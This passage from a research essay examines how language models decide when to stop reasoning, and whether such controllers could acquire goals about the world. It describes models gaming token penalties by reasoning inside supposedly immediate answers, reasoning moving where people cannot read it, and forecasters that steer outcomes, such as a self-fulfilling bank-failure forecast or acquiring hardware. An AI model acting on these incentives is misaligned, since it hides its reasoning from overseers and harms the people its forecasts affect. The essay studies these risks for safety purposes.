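where *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (They also subtract the original model's average score on the question, which doesn't affect the choice.) Thinking is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than δ. The charge is the same for a short chain as for a long one, so nothing in this formula encourages the model to think briefly once it has started.

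At first the model always thought before answering. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a choice the model never makes, so Zhang and colleagues forced half of the training responses to skip thinking. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems, the hardest of which comes from the AIME competition.

| Bonus δ | Change in average accuracy | Change in average length | AIME problems answered without thinking | AIME accuracy |
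|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 points | −33% | 0.2% | 34.8% |
| 0.02 | +2.9 points | −39% | 21% | 31.3% |
| 0.05 | +2.4 points | −53% | 40% | 31.0% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 points | −65% | 84% | 26.7% |

With the largest bonus, the model skips thinking on most of the AIME problems, and its accuracy is eight points lower than with no bonus. Its average reward is about 0.35 per problem, 0.267 from correct answers and 0.084 from bonuses. The model trained with no bonus would get almost exactly the same reward under that scoring. The lower accuracy therefore results from the size of the bonus, δ, and not from the model stopping too soon, so an engineer who dislikes it would need to change δ.

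A model of this kind can choose between its two modes with a single token, so *AdaThinking-E* (2026) rewards that token separately from the rest of the response.

Models sometimes learn to compute in ways that their training doesn't penalize. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes models that receive the bonus for skipping thought but then reason at length inside the supposedly immediate answer. Zhang and colleagues looked for this by checking immediate answers for words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The share containing such words rose from 0.9% to 4.2% in their 7-billion-parameter model but didn't rise in the smaller one. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* addresses this by limiting the length of immediate answers, with a separate limit for each question. Graves's halting networks had similarly run many passes under a penalty that barely counted them. In both cases, training optimized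 the penalty as written, which didn't cover all the computation.

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that play Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Before each move, the model can write a new plan or keep the old one. The paper defines the advantage of planning as the expected increase in future reward from replacing the current plan. The model never calculates this quantity. Its training maximizes the game's reward minus a penalty for each token of planning.

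Paglieri and colleagues first tested a 70-billion-parameter model, without further training, on fixed planning schedules. It did best when it planned every few moves, and worse when it planned before every move or never. In a second game, about finding a path through a graph, the model that always planned doubled back the most. They think that replanning too often made its behaviour unstable. Telling models to plan only when necessary didn't help, since they tended to plan always or never.

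Paglieri and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two stages. It first learned to imitate games played by a larger model that planned at varying intervals, and then trained by reinforcement learning. Without the first stage, a model allowed to plan did worse than one that wasn't. With both stages, the 8-billion-parameter model slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model without this training (0.387 against 0.379) while writing 85% fewer tokens.

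Raising the penalty for planning made the model write fewer and shorter plans, with little effect on its score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that it had begun to plan without writing its plans down. If they are right, penalizing visible reasoning moves some of it where people can't read it. Alternatively, many of the written plans may never have been useful.

Other methods train a model to meet a length that someone else chooses. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) rewards the model both for answering correctly and for keeping to the length stated in the prompt. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes applying this method to a reasoning model, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. A model trained this way learns to use a given budget well, but the person writing the prompt decides how much reasoning the question deserves.

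### Overthinking and stopping too soon

Zhang and colleagues give an example of overthinking. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had to work out how far apart two cars would be two hours after one going 70 miles per hour passed another going 60. It wrote more than 2,600 tokens before answering 20 miles. On the easiest competition problems in their tests, the same model was slightly more accurate when it answered without reasoning first.

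The first of these failures may come from the reward rather than the controller. If training rewards only correct answers, using more tokens doesn't lower the reward, so a long check that almost never finds an error is still worth making. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning tends to make outputs longer and longer. A per-token penalty would discourage this.

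A penalty on tokens can't explain why more thinking would lower accuracy. The same paper cites a study by Su and colleagues, which found that for a given model and question, very short and very long responses were less often correct. That alone doesn't prove that length does harm, since a model may write more because it has already gone wrong and is stuck. However, the paper also cites an analysis by Ghosal and colleagues, in which forcing a model to reason for longer spread its answers more widely and could make them less accurate. When a model's later answers are worse than its earlier ones, it should stop even if using more tokens carries no penalty.

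Stopping too soon is easiest to see when several questions share a budget. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each exam had a single token budget, and the models could see how many points each problem was worth. A good strategy would favour problems that offer many points for few tokens.

The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given and used fewer tokens on the later ones. On 20-problem exams, the number of tokens used on a problem had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its point value. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on only 23% of the problems. The models used more tokens on harder problems, but this effect weakened as the exams grew longer. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty after starting a problem and don't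 plan for it. When asked to plan, the models spread their tokens more evenly but didn't direct them to the problems worth more points.

This is roughly what we would expect if training had treated each question separately. Spending a token on one question would then never leave fewer for another, so the models would have had no chance to learn how much that token could have helped on other questions. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether training on shared budgets would correct the problem.

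A separate controller can improve on these habits. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) adds an agent that decides how to use the available computation. Across three frontier models and four benchmarks, this agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget, so some of the gain probably came from additional computation rather than better choices.

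### What probes and interventions find inside

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from a network's internal state. If it succeeds, the state contains that information, though the network may not use it. Several probes have detected information that would help a model decide when to stop.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that a probe can give well-calibrated estimates of the probability that an intermediate answer is correct. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), probes could predict from the first few reasoning tokens whether the final answer would be correct. The researchers balanced the problems by difficulty, so the probes weren't merely recognizing easy questions. *SpecExit* (2025) trains a small network to predict how far the reasoning has progressed, which avoids interrupting the model to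 ask for an answer. Interrupting takes extra computation and works less well for programming than for mathematics.

Models don't seem to make full use of this information. In an example from *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a model was asked about the phrase "New World Order". A probe predicted the model's final answer with high confidence from the first step, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term. On MMLU, stopping as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the model's tokens and kept 97% of its performance. But if training didn't penalize token use, the model could have tracked its progress accurately and still had no incentive to stop.

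Interventions test whether an internal signal affects behaviour. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a model's internal states during fast and slow reasoning and extracts the direction in which they differ. The researchers cut the two kinds of text to about the same length so that the direction wouldn't simply reflect how far into the response the model was. Adding the direction to the model's state at every token changes how quickly it reasons. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses a similar method on school mathematics problems and makes the reasoning longer or shorter while accuracy holds steady.

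These results show that reasoning models represent something about their own success and that researchers can control the length of reasoning by intervening inside the model, but not that a model estimates the value of computation. That value can differ between cases where the probability of being correct is the same. For example, a perfect probe for correctness would read 0.5 both for a model predicting a fair coin flip and for a model halfway through a multiplication with a 50% chance of having the right answer. More computation wouldn't improve the coin prediction, but finishing the multiplication could reduce the expected Brier loss by as much as 0.25.

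The interventions are ambiguous in a different way. A direction that lengthens reasoning might change the model's estimate of how much another step would help, or it might equally make the model write in the more hesitant style of its slow training examples.

Engineers can build the missing estimate themselves. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains one network to predict how much more computation a response will take and another to predict how good the result will be. The value of computation depends on both. But these networks guide training, and the trained model needn't contain either estimate.

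To test whether a model has learned unaided to estimate how much further reasoning would improve its answer, researchers could pause it at many points and measure the actual improvement by sampling continuations from each. They could then look for an internal quantity that tracks this improvement among points where the answer is equally likely to be correct. If the model uses this quantity to decide when to stop, changing it should change when the model stops, and models trained with a higher token penalty should continue only at larger values.

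## Is a more accurate estimate a goal about the world?

The Brier score measures how far a forecast is from what happened, so a system can improve its score by changing either the forecast or the outcome. Suppose a system has to forecast each evening whether the lawn from the first section will be wet in the morning. It is wet on 40.5% of mornings, so the honest forecast is 0.405, with an expected loss of 0.405 × 0.595, or about 0.24. If the system could run the sprinkler every night, the lawn would be wet on 83.8% of mornings. The honest forecast would then be 0.838, and the expected loss would fall to about 0.14.

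A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because the system reports its actual belief in both cases. The leftover term in the score, *p*(1 − *p*), shrinks both when the system computes more and when the lawn becomes more predictable. Whether a controller that maximizes accuracy has a reason to touch the sprinkler depends on what its estimates are supposed to match.

### When a belief changes the facts

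The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", that mistake is in the record. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, use the example to explain how beliefs differ from desires. A desire is like the shopping list because acting on it should make the world match it, while a belief is like the detective's record because it should match the world as it is.

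They are defending accuracy-first epistemology, the view that closeness to the truth is what ultimately makes a belief good. This view runs into trouble when beliefs affect the facts. In a case that Hilary Greaves raised in 2013, Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten more children are in a summerhouse. The ten can read her mind. If her credence (degree of belief) that the first child is there is *x*, each of the others will come out to play with probability 1 − *x*/2. Suppose her credences about those ten match their chances. Her expected Brier loss, added up over all eleven children, is

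(1 − *x*)² + 10 × (*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2) = 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*².

If Emily fully believes what she sees, *x* is 1 and the loss is 2.5. If she becomes certain that no child is there, the loss is 1, because she is wrong about that child and exactly right about the other ten. Maximizing accuracy therefore seems to require her to deny what she plainly sees.

Konek and Levinstein reply that this confuses a state of belief with the act of adopting it. Let *L*(*q*, *w*) be the loss of credences *q* if the world is *w*. The two expected losses are

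state: Σ *P*(*w*) *L*(*q*, *w*)
act: Σ *P*(*w* if she adopts *q*) *L*(*q*, *w*).

If Emily talks herself out of believing that the child is there, she still has the evidence that it is. Given that evidence, other credences are more accurate than hers, so her state is irrational. Adopting that state gets her the most accuracy, but Konek and Levinstein think this makes it useful, not reasonable as a belief. They compare it to giving your partner socks for a birthday along with a pill that makes people want socks. The socks match the desire perfectly, but a good present should fit what your partner already wants.

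In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr also thinks that beliefs should follow the evidence, but denies that the aim of accuracy can explain why. In Carr's example, a yoga student learns that her credence in managing a handstand will become her actual chance of managing it. A credence of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25, while certainty that she will succeed or that she will fail has none, because either would make itself true. Someone who aimed at accuracy would therefore have to be certain. But her evidence favours neither success nor failure, and Carr thinks 0.5 is a perfectly reasonable response to it.

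The formula for states gives the answer Carr wants, but only by rating credences in worlds where nobody holds them. Carr argues that it therefore can't measure how accurate a person would be, and that its defenders must give another reason for using it. Konek and Levinstein see no problem here. In a similar case about a man leaping across a chasm, they accept every credence from 0 to 1, because each matches the chance it produces.

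The dispute is about belief, whereas a metareasoning controller chooses acts. The probability a predictor reports can be judged as a state, but the system runs another computation for the accuracy it will produce. Konek and Levinstein call evaluating an act by what it will produce practical, "whether you care primarily about accuracy or apple pie". Their examples of acts that could improve accuracy include building the Large Hadron Collider and reading your sister's diary. So their defence of accuracy as a standard for beliefs doesn't show that a controller pursuing accuracy would avoid interfering with the world.

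### Trading one answer for others

Emily gives up accuracy about one child to gain it about ten. Berker (2013) argues in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* that such trades are a general problem for theories that derive what we should believe from the value of having true beliefs. Critics of utilitarianism similarly object that sacrificing one person to save five ignores the separateness of persons. In one of Berker's examples, an atheist scientist can get a research grant only by coming to believe in God, and the research would lead to many new true beliefs. Hardly anyone would say this gives the scientist evidence, or the right kind of reason, for believing in God.

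A defender of the approach can answer, as *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes, that we should believe what fits our evidence because this gives us the best chance of reaching the truth. This answer works in ordinary cases but not in another of Berker's examples, which Carr retells. A patient will recover from an illness if she believes she will, although 80% of people with the illness don't recover. If she ignores the statistics and believes she will recover, her belief will be true.

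The scientist's trade is possible for a prediction system if training adds up accuracy over many queries, because a bad answer now could be worthwhile if it made later queries easier. A per-query objective removes the reason for the trade, because later answers don't count. This objective doesn't help with the handstand, where a single belief about a single event is enough to create the problem. Engineers have to fix that by changing what the estimate is meant to match.

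### What the estimate is supposed to match

An estimate's target could be an actual outcome, such as whether the grass is wet tomorrow. It could also be the posterior for a given prior and data, or a mathematical fact, such as whether 2,021 is prime.

Let π be the posterior probability that the answer to a query is yes, and *q* the system's report. If the report doesn't affect the outcome, the expected Brier loss has the same form as in the first section, with π in place of the system's belief:

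(*q* − π)² + π(1 − π).

The first term is the error that remains because the system hasn't computed enough. The second is the uncertainty that the data leave open, which no computation can reduce. A controller whose reward depends on future outcomes can gain by reducing the first term through computation, or by acting on the world to make the outcome more predictable, as the sprinkler did.

Now suppose the reward depends only on (*q* − π)² and a penalty for computation. An action that changes the lawn but leaves the data and the system's calculations alone doesn't change the report *q*, which comes from those calculations, or π, which depends only on the prior and the data. However intelligent the system is and however well it understands sprinklers, such an action can't improve the reward, and it makes the reward worse if it takes any effort that counts against the system.

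The conclusion is more obvious when the target is mathematical. The number 2,021 is 43 × 47, and nothing anyone does will make it prime. The posterior is also a mathematical fact, even when the query is about rain. If the gardener changes how often the grass gets wet from now on, the original table still gives a posterior of 0.457. Bengio and colleagues rely on this when they describe the posterior as a deterministic function of the data. Their Predictor gets closer to the posterior with more computation, not more data.

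Engineers can score a network against recorded outcomes, but not directly against the posterior, since calculating the posterior is the problem the network is supposed to solve. With enough suitable records, reporting the right probabilities gives the lowest average loss, and the network can't change outcomes that occurred before it existed. The danger comes from scoring forecasts against events that happen after their release, because the forecasts could influence those events.

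Suppose two versions of a forecasting network, A and B, do equally well on ten years of lawn records. After release, both keep adjusting to recent mornings, but something about how B presents its forecasts leads the gardener to run the sprinkler every night. B's average loss falls towards 0.14 while A's stays at 0.24. An engineer who keeps the version with the lower error will keep B, and many such rounds will select strongly for influence over gardeners, even if neither network plans anything. Selecting for long-run accuracy on live outcomes therefore favours networks that make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues warn that choosing between saved versions of a network by their error after deployment would create pressure to steer the world, and their design allows only measurements on the fixed dataset.

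A fixed target gives a controller no reason to alter the subject of a query, but the target may be bad. Bengio and colleagues mention that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection so that a perfectly accurate posterior leads to harmful decisions. An engineer can also choose the wrong target by mistake. If a person marks the answers, the target is that person's verdict, which persuasion can change even when the question is whether 2,021 is prime. If the target is whatever a file contains, editing the file changes the target.

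### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some forecasts affect their subject without anyone intending it. Suppose depositors closely follow a system that publishes the probability that their bank will fail this month. If the published probability is below 0.3, they stay calm and the chance of failure is 0.05. If it is 0.3 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 0.98.

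A forecast of 0.40 would be wrong as soon as the system published it, because the chance would jump to 0.98. Only two forecasts remain correct after publication, 0.05 and 0.98. Each is a fixed point, meaning that publishing it produces exactly the chance it states. Their expected losses are

0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196.

A forecast of 0.98 has the lowest expected loss of any the system could publish. A controller whose reward came from realised outcomes would do best by publishing that forecast, which would be perfectly calibrated and would ruin the bank.

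Bengio and colleagues keep this choice out of the Predictor by treating publication as an intervention. The Predictor estimates the probability that the bank would fail if the system published *q*. For each *q*, the data support a single answer, which is 0.05 when *q* is below 0.3 and 0.98 otherwise. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, then chooses between the fixed points by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which is safer.

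Sometimes there is no fixed point. Konek and Levinstein describe an employee, Alice, whose insecure boss will certainly promote her if her credence in being promoted is below 0.5, and certainly won't otherwise. If a forecast affected Alice's promotion in the same way, every possible forecast would be wrong. In such cases the scaffold can choose the forecast closest to the chance it produces, which for Alice is 0.5 and is still off by 0.5.

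Choosing between 0.05 and 0.98 is a decision about what happens to the bank, so it needs some standard other than accuracy. Putting that decision in readable code makes it visible, but a controller could still make the decision by accident. Suppose the system looks for a consistent forecast by guessing a number, working out the chance that publishing it would produce, and using the result as its next guess. It settles on 0.05 if it starts from 0.2, and on 0.98 if it starts from 0.4. A controller that picks the first guess therefore determines whether the bank survives, even though it has only chosen where to start a calculation. Training on a fixed dataset wouldn't reward a high first guess for its effect on the bank, but it could leave the controller with a habit of guessing high for some unrelated reason, and the depositors would react the same way.

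### Computation and experiment

Good's theorem applies in the same way to experiments and computations, and under the Brier score the benefit of either is the expected squared change in the belief. A computation brings the report closer to the posterior for the data the system already has, while an experiment adds data and so changes the posterior itself.

The earlier system answered 0.70 when someone asked whether it had rained. Working through both sprinkler cases corrects its answer to 0.457. Reading a water meter that shows whether the sprinkler ran would then move its belief to 0.24 if the sprinkler ran and to 0.82 if it didn't.

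| Step | Expected gain, scored against whether it rained | Expected gain, scored against the posterior for the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Work through both sprinkler cases | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Then read the meter and report the new belief | 0.080 | −0.080 |

The calculation is equally valuable whether the system is scored on being right about the rain or on how close its report is to the posterior for the original data. Reading the meter is more valuable than the calculation under the first score, but it lowers the second because it moves the report away from a posterior the system had already reached. A controller rewarded only on the second score would have no reason to read the meter, even if reading it took no effort.

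A system under this restriction can still help with science, which depends on finding new data, because it can calculate how useful an experiment would be from the data it already has. The figure of 0.080, for example, came from the original table, without anyone looking at the meter. A person could ask the system which of several experiments would reduce uncertainty the most, and then decide whether to run it. Bengio and colleagues propose something similar in the 2025 version of Scientist AI, where predictions help people design experiments and no reinforcement-learning agent has to carry out the research.

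One can distinguish computations from experiments by asking whether an ideal reasoner, who already knows every consequence of the data, could learn anything from them. Such a reasoner would learn nothing from factorizing 2,021 or from running a program whose inputs are all in the data, so those are computations. It could learn something from a thermometer, a web search or an email to a meteorologist, so those are experiments, even if a programmer calls them from the same menu as the computations.

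The controller's list of computations matters because it may include experiments, which can have side effects. A web search sends a message to someone else's computer, and a meteorologist who is asked a question may act on it. An engineer who adds such tools to the list gives the controller actions in the world, perhaps without noticing. These tools can break the assumption behind Good's theorem that gathering information doesn't change the facts.

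In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design, engineers can add new observations to the dataset, but only between training runs. The larger dataset then defines the posterior for a new Predictor. The current run uses the old dataset, so training doesn't reward the current Predictor for influencing what data people collect next. Whether the training rules can keep the target fixed in practice is a further problem.

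### The means are still in the world

Even if the quantity being estimated never changes, the system needs chips, electricity and time to estimate it. In the worked query from the second section, each check carried a penalty of 0.05, and the best policy had an expected total loss of 0.202. If the penalty fell to 0.025, the same policy would have an expected total loss of 0.129. That is a reduction of 0.073 per query, although the question, the data and the correct answer would not change. A controller could therefore in principle have a reason to acquire hardware that lowers the penalty, even if it had no reason to change the lawn.

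A metalevel decision process rules this out by definition, because its only actions are computing and stopping, with penalties set in advance. On a real machine, a computation also uses memory and power, and it may be able to start other programs or delay a deadline. A fixed target doesn't limit these effects, so engineers have to examine the machine and its permissions to find out which are possible.

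## Does choosing computations make a system an agent?

A controller that can only choose to continue computing or stop may still make thousands of choices while answering one query, and training favours the choices that lead to better answers. Whether this makes it an agent depends partly on the definition of "agent", and researchers have proposed several precise definitions that disagree even about very simple controllers.

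### The argument that tools become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the most forceful case that choosing computations turns a system into an agent. A tool AI only answers questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. For example, it might predict which chemicals would make useful drugs, and doctors would then run the trials. Gwern expects agents to replace such tools for two reasons.

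One reason is economic, since people usually want a result rather than advice on how to get it, and waiting for a person to approve each step slows the work down. If human review takes half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

The other reason bears directly on metareasoning. Gwern argues that a predictor becomes more accurate by taking actions, and lists actions at several levels:

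- During a computation, a network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on, what to look up in memory and how long to keep computing. The halting networks of Graves and of Banino and colleagues are both on the list.
- During training, a system can choose which examples to learn from next and how far to adjust its weights.
- When it needs more data, it can choose which examples to ask a person to label.
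- During design, it can choose the number of layers and other settings of a new network.
- In the outside world, it can choose which experiments to run.

Choosing which examples to learn from can greatly reduce the number a system needs. Gwern cites a toy problem in which the number needed for an error of ε falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). Suppose a system has to learn the pass mark of an exam scored from 0 to 1,000, and can check whether a paper with a given score passed. It needs about a thousand results to find the exact mark if the papers are chosen at random, but only ten if it always checks the middle of the remaining range.

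Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent that does nothing except communicate is a tool, so tools are a special case of agents. An agent can therefore match a tool by only communicating, and it can do better when other actions help.

### What the argument proves

Like Good's theorem, the proof relies on the fact that adding options can't lower the best achievable result. It is less informative about the results that training achieves. Gwern accepts that an agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. An extra choice can also do harm during training. In Popescu and colleagues' arithmetic networks, training a halting unit together with the rest of the network made the network's computations worse.

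These premises all concern competitiveness. Users prefer results, human approval takes time, and choosing computations and data improves accuracy. If they are true, developers will be under pressure to build systems that make more choices. But none of them implies that a system which chooses its computations well will prefer some states of the world to others. That conclusion also requires assuming that learning to choose at one level creates goals at the levels beyond it.

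Gwern comes closest to this premise in claiming that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, that there are only layers, and that a system can do more if it controls more of them. This is a fair description of real machines, but engineers can grant control of one layer without granting the next. For example, a halting unit doesn't need access to the web. The Scientist AI design already lets the Explainer choose intermediate statements, while people decide which experiments to run.

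One of Gwern's examples does involve a goal about the world. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, and the lead researcher called the change the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system could "lead the users toward a different state" because its training accounted for the later effects of each recommendation. The incentive to influence people came from that reward, not from choosing computations.

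"Action" also has a very broad meaning in this argument. Gwern's list includes attention, the mechanism by which most language models weight different parts of their input. Ordinary gradients train attention like the rest of the network, without reinforcement learning. If attention counts as an action, nearly every language model takes actions because of its architecture, and the Predictor would do so before anyone added a controller.

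Critics can also reply that choosing training examples or the number of passes falls far short of autonomy. A system might choose freely from a short list that engineers have approved but be unable to do anything else. This reply is convincing as long as the list contains only computations. Gwern quotes a warning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that software planning its own search might decide to acquire more computing power first. It could carry out that plan only if it had some way to act outside the search.

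### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the idea of a tool AI in 2011 and later explained it with the example of Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no goal that would lead it to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

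In the passage that Gwern quotes, Karnofsky says that a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. A tool then displays and explains that action, whereas an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate these two steps, so they can choose which kind of system to build.

This division doesn't work for a controller, because nobody could approve thousands of computations one at a time. Like Karnofsky's agent, the controller works out what to compute next and then computes it. But Google Maps presumably does this too, since it can't score every possible route and must choose which to consider. The distinction between tools and agents therefore makes sense only for a system's final output. By that standard, a predictor that displays a probability is a tool, however it chose its computations.

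Gwern replies that Google Maps is a "secret agent". Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps the ones people use more, so the service as a whole adjusts to its own effects on drivers. Karnofsky is describing the program as it runs on a given day, while Gwern includes the company that keeps changing it. The two descriptions are compatible, and the same ambiguity arises for any trained controller.

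### Three pillars

Bengio and colleagues define an agent as having three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Removing any one of these properties should prevent most of the ways people could lose control of an AI.

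Under the definition of goal-directedness, a small change in training can give a classifier a preference. A classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic score has none, but one whose training counts errors on one class twice does. In the wet-lawn example, the best reported probability of rain is 0.46 under the ordinary score and 0.92/(0.92 + 0.54), or 0.63, if errors on rainy nights count twice.

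A controller could introduce a similar preference even if the score were neutral. The incoherent predictor from the first section gave a quick answer of 0.70, then corrected it to 0.46 after working through the sprinkler cases. A controller that stopped early whenever the current answer favoured rain, and otherwise kept computing, would leave many such errors uncorrected. The predictor's answers would lean towards rain, although the controller never chose what to report.

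Bengio and colleagues add that a goal requires a persistent state, since the system has to keep track of what it has chosen to pursue. A halting unit stores its progress only until the query ends. However, its weights persist across queries, and a chess program can prefer winning without remembering earlier games. Without memory, a system can't easily carry out a plan over several queries, but it could still have a fixed preference that influences every answer.

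### Would it change if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of moving in the direction it chooses and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns about the change will switch to choosing left, and this makes it an agent.

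The exact test also identifies the goal. Every variable has a mechanism, the rule by which its causes determine its value. For a decision such as the mouse's choice of direction, the mechanism is the policy. A variable *W* is a goal of a decision *V* if two conditions hold:

- The policy for *V* responds to changes in the mechanism of *W*, even after experimenters cut off every effect of *W* on other variables.
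- The policy stops responding if they cut off every effect of *V*.

Getting the cheese meets both conditions. The mouse's position fails the first, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its position no longer affected its chance of getting the cheese. Position therefore matters to the mouse only as a means of getting the cheese.

A thermostat isn't an agent under this definition because it would behave the same way if the heater began to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its weights are frozen, but the policy together with its training process is. They think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates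 them.

A halting unit fits this pattern. If an engineer lowered the penalty in the worked query to 0.01, a frozen unit would still stop at a lead of two, but a retrained unit would continue to three. The unit and its training together form an agent whose goal is a low training loss.

The same is true of an ordinary predictor, as another of their examples shows. Some reinforcement learning systems contain a critic, which estimates the reward for each action, and an actor, which uses those estimates to choose actions. The critic's training penalizes the squared difference between its estimate and the actual reward, much like the Brier score. Under the definition, the critic is an agent whose goal is accuracy. But the critic and actor influence the reward together, so someone who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence it. A predictor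 and its scaffold could combine in the same way, so engineers can't establish that a whole system lacks goals by examining its controller alone.

The definition also suggests an experiment. Engineers could train a controller twice from the same starting point and the same records of the lawn, once with a gardener who acts on the system's answers and once with a gardener who ignores them. If the two controllers differ, the answers' effect on the lawn has influenced training. If the dataset stays fixed throughout, the controllers must be identical, because the gardener's actions cannot affect training.

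Scoring a system on predictions instead of real outcomes doesn't always provide this protection. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward a recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it wouldn't gain by changing the real user. But a model fitted to past behaviour may capture how recommendations shift people's opinions, and the system would then still adapt to how it can influence people. A controller rewarded according to a model's forecast of its accuracy would have the same weakness if the model had learned from what happened after earlier answers.

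### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

The test in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer, and that answer can depend on which variables the researcher labels as mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure that avoids this dependence. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

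Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's decisions. The first assumes that the system pursues a given goal with some level of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible. The second treats every option as equally likely. For a decision *D* with *n* options,

MEG = max<sub>*m*</sub> E[ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( ln *m*(*D*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *m*(*D*) is the probability that the first prediction gave to the option the system took, and the maximum is over levels of competence. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always does has a MEG of ln 2, or 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options.

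The measure can be applied to stopping. Suppose a network is at 50% confidence after its first pass on every query. Half the queries are multiplications, on which another pass would reduce the expected loss by 0.10, and half are coin flips, on which it would achieve nothing. With a penalty of 0.05 per pass, continuing gains 0.05 on a multiplication and loses 0.05 on a coin flip. A halting unit that makes the better choice 90% of the time has a MEG of

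ln 2 + 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.37

with respect to accuracy minus the penalty. A rule that continues until confidence reaches 90% would continue on every query. The goal then predicts its choices no better than chance, so its MEG is zero.

In the worked query, however, the same 90% threshold does what an optimal controller does, because confidence is 80% at a lead of one and 94% at a lead of two. Its MEG there is 0.69 for each decision, the highest possible. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on the situations a system meets, and that a goal that fits the behaviour in one set of situations may fit badly in another.

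The maximum MEG rises with the number of options. A controller that picks one of a thousand tools at each step could reach ln 1,000, or 6.9, per decision. An earlier measure by Laurent Orseau and colleagues is based on how much a goal compresses the description of a system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that a single two-way choice leaves nothing to compress. MEG gives a small value for such a choice.

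MEG is also lower for goals that are easy to reach by accident. In an experiment on a grid with a cliff, widening the target from one square to two reduced the best policy's MEG from 37.8 to 21.4. When the researchers instead measured MEG for whichever goal best fitted the behaviour, it fell only from 34.3 to 32.1, because the policy still went to the nearest square and a narrower goal described that behaviour well.

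MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any goal that the system's decisions can't affect. If a controller's choices change only the reported probability, and nobody acts on the report, the controller can't be goal-directed towards the lawn. They also prove that if a system can affect a distant target only through intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. So an engineer who suspects that a tool-using controller is steering next month's outcomes can look for evidence in what its tools change today.

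The choice of variables needs care. Any predictable system has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, so measuring a halting unit's goal-directedness towards the number of passes would be pointless. Leaving out the variable that the system is steering gives a misleadingly low figure.

### Search inside the system

Other definitions depend on how a system works inside. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the search. A trained network that runs such a search is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used to train it. The term refers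 to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

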